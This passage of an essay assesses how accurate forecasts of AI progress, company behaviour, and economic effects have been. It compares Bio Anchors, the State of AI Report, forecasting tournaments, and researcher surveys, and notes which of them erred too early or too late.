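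Predicting from trends when AGI will arrive also requires guessing how much computing power AGI needs. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that most premises of Cotra's brain-based model were right but that its central date, in the 2050s, was about twenty years too late. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, and the median moved from 2053 to 2043. The Forecasting Research Institute's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that a similar model from Epoch AI, with more recent data, gave 2036 for AI that transforms society. So far, though, critics have judged Cotra's date mainly against newer forecasts, and it would still prove right if AGI arrived in 2052.

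Research on older technologies suggests that these difficulties are normal. *Modeling Progress in AI* (Brundage, 2015) summarises reviews which found that short-term technology forecasts generally beat long-term ones, that numerical forecasts beat descriptive ones, and that forecasts of AI based on models beat those based on intuition. In 2013, Fye and colleagues evaluated a large collection of technology forecasts and found that numerical methods were best at predicting when something would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would happen. They also found that forecasts were about as likely to be too early as too late. AI executives' forecasts look unusual by comparison, because they are nearly always too early.

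Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti studied predictions from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020. The predictions were fairly accurate overall, and clearly more accurate about gathering and processing information than about weapons and other physical equipment. In 2016, AI researchers were likewise too optimistic about robots, and Musk was too optimistic about cars.

### Predicting what companies will do

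Most of these comparisons concern what AI can do, but forecasters who rely on executives' motives usually want to know what companies will do. The yearly predictions in the State of AI Report (2026) are more relevant to that question. The report scored 57% on 69 predictions, counting partial successes as half. Its latest batch was one of the weakest, with two of its ten predictions fully correct.

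Up to the 2024 edition, they scored 75% on predictions about industry actions, such as product launches, 63% on research, 44% on hardware, and 38% each on investment and geopolitics. These differences are suggestive at best, since investment and geopolitics had four predictions each. They scored 67% on policy, which doesn't fit their own view that governments are harder to predict on a one-year deadline than AI companies.

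Their errors were usually about timing. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip makers would become part of the trade war between the United States and China, and a year later they marked this as a miss. By 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. In 2023 they predicted that within a year someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model, but this took longer. So these writers expected events too early, whereas superforecasters in the same years underestimated how soon AI would gain new abilities.

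Whether 57% is good depends on how likely the events were. The writers say they mostly choose unusual events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition. If such events happened 20% of the time, a forecaster picking them at random would expect about 14 full hits in 69, and the writers had 33. If the true rate were 50%, their record would be no better than chance. Nobody has calculated the base rate for each prediction, so their score can't be compared directly with a tournament result.

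### Abilities, jobs and growth

The direction of the error depends more on the type of question than on the method.

| Method | Sample | Type of question | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion tournament | 169 people; 4 AI questions | AI test and competition results | Too slow, superforecasters most |
| Persuasion tournament | Same people; 2 climate questions | Climate technology | Too fast, experts most |
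| LEAP panel | Experts, superforecasters and the public | AI test scores, use and revenue | Too slow |
| AI Impacts survey, 2016 | 352 researchers | 32 milestones | About right; slow on language, fast on robots |
| AI Impacts survey, 2024 | Over 1,000 researchers | Major mathematics problem | Far too slow, if the proof holds |
| One-year forecasts in Epoch AI's review | Median forecasts on five tests | AI test scores | About right or too slow |
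| Extending METR's recent trend | One series of tests | Length of software tasks | Close on tests; too fast for real work, according to Naam |
| State of AI Report | 69 predictions | Mostly research and industry | Often too early |
| Company leaders, according to Todd | Public statements over 18 months | AI abilities | Slightly too fast |
| Most forecasters, according to Todd | Informal comparison | Employment and GDP | About right so far |

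Cautious forecasts of AI's abilities were nearly always less accurate than bolder ones, but cautious forecasts of its effects on employment and growth have done better. Most forecasters expected no large effects by now, and Todd, who agreed with them, says there haven't been any. But the evidence covers only a short period, over which it is easy to predict no change. The fall in employment among young workers in occupations exposed to AI may also be the start of a larger decline.

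AI companies' revenue and the use of AI at work both grew faster than most forecasters expected, so the division between fast and slow effects is not simply one between technology and the economy. The slower effects are those that depend on reorganising work. Precedents such as electrification are therefore more useful for forecasting jobs and economic growth than for forecasting models' test scores, where executives have an advantage because they know about unreleased models.

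The LEAP panel's early forecasts offer a way to check this before 2030. Gizmodo reports that experts expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by that year. If this is the same measure as the 5.7% at the end of 2025, use would have to grow by only about 26% a year to reach 18%. If use grew much faster than that without a visible effect on employment or output, it would show that slow adoption isn't the only thing holding back the economic effects.

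### Does a good record carry over to distant risks?

In the persuasion tournament, participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks to humanity. Some accurate forecasters were worried about these risks and others were not, so accuracy about 2025 is little help in deciding whose forecasts for 2100 to trust.

In Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that probabilities of human extinction from AI, unlike most numerical forecasts, don't come from any validated method. They don't object to forecasting AI in general, and Narayanan advises LEAP. Their argument applies as much to low estimates from superforecasters as to high ones from executives.

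More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written about AI risk for decades, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts' forecast by 9 to 1, but otherwise it will favour the superforecasters' by only about 1.09 to 1 (0.99/0.91).
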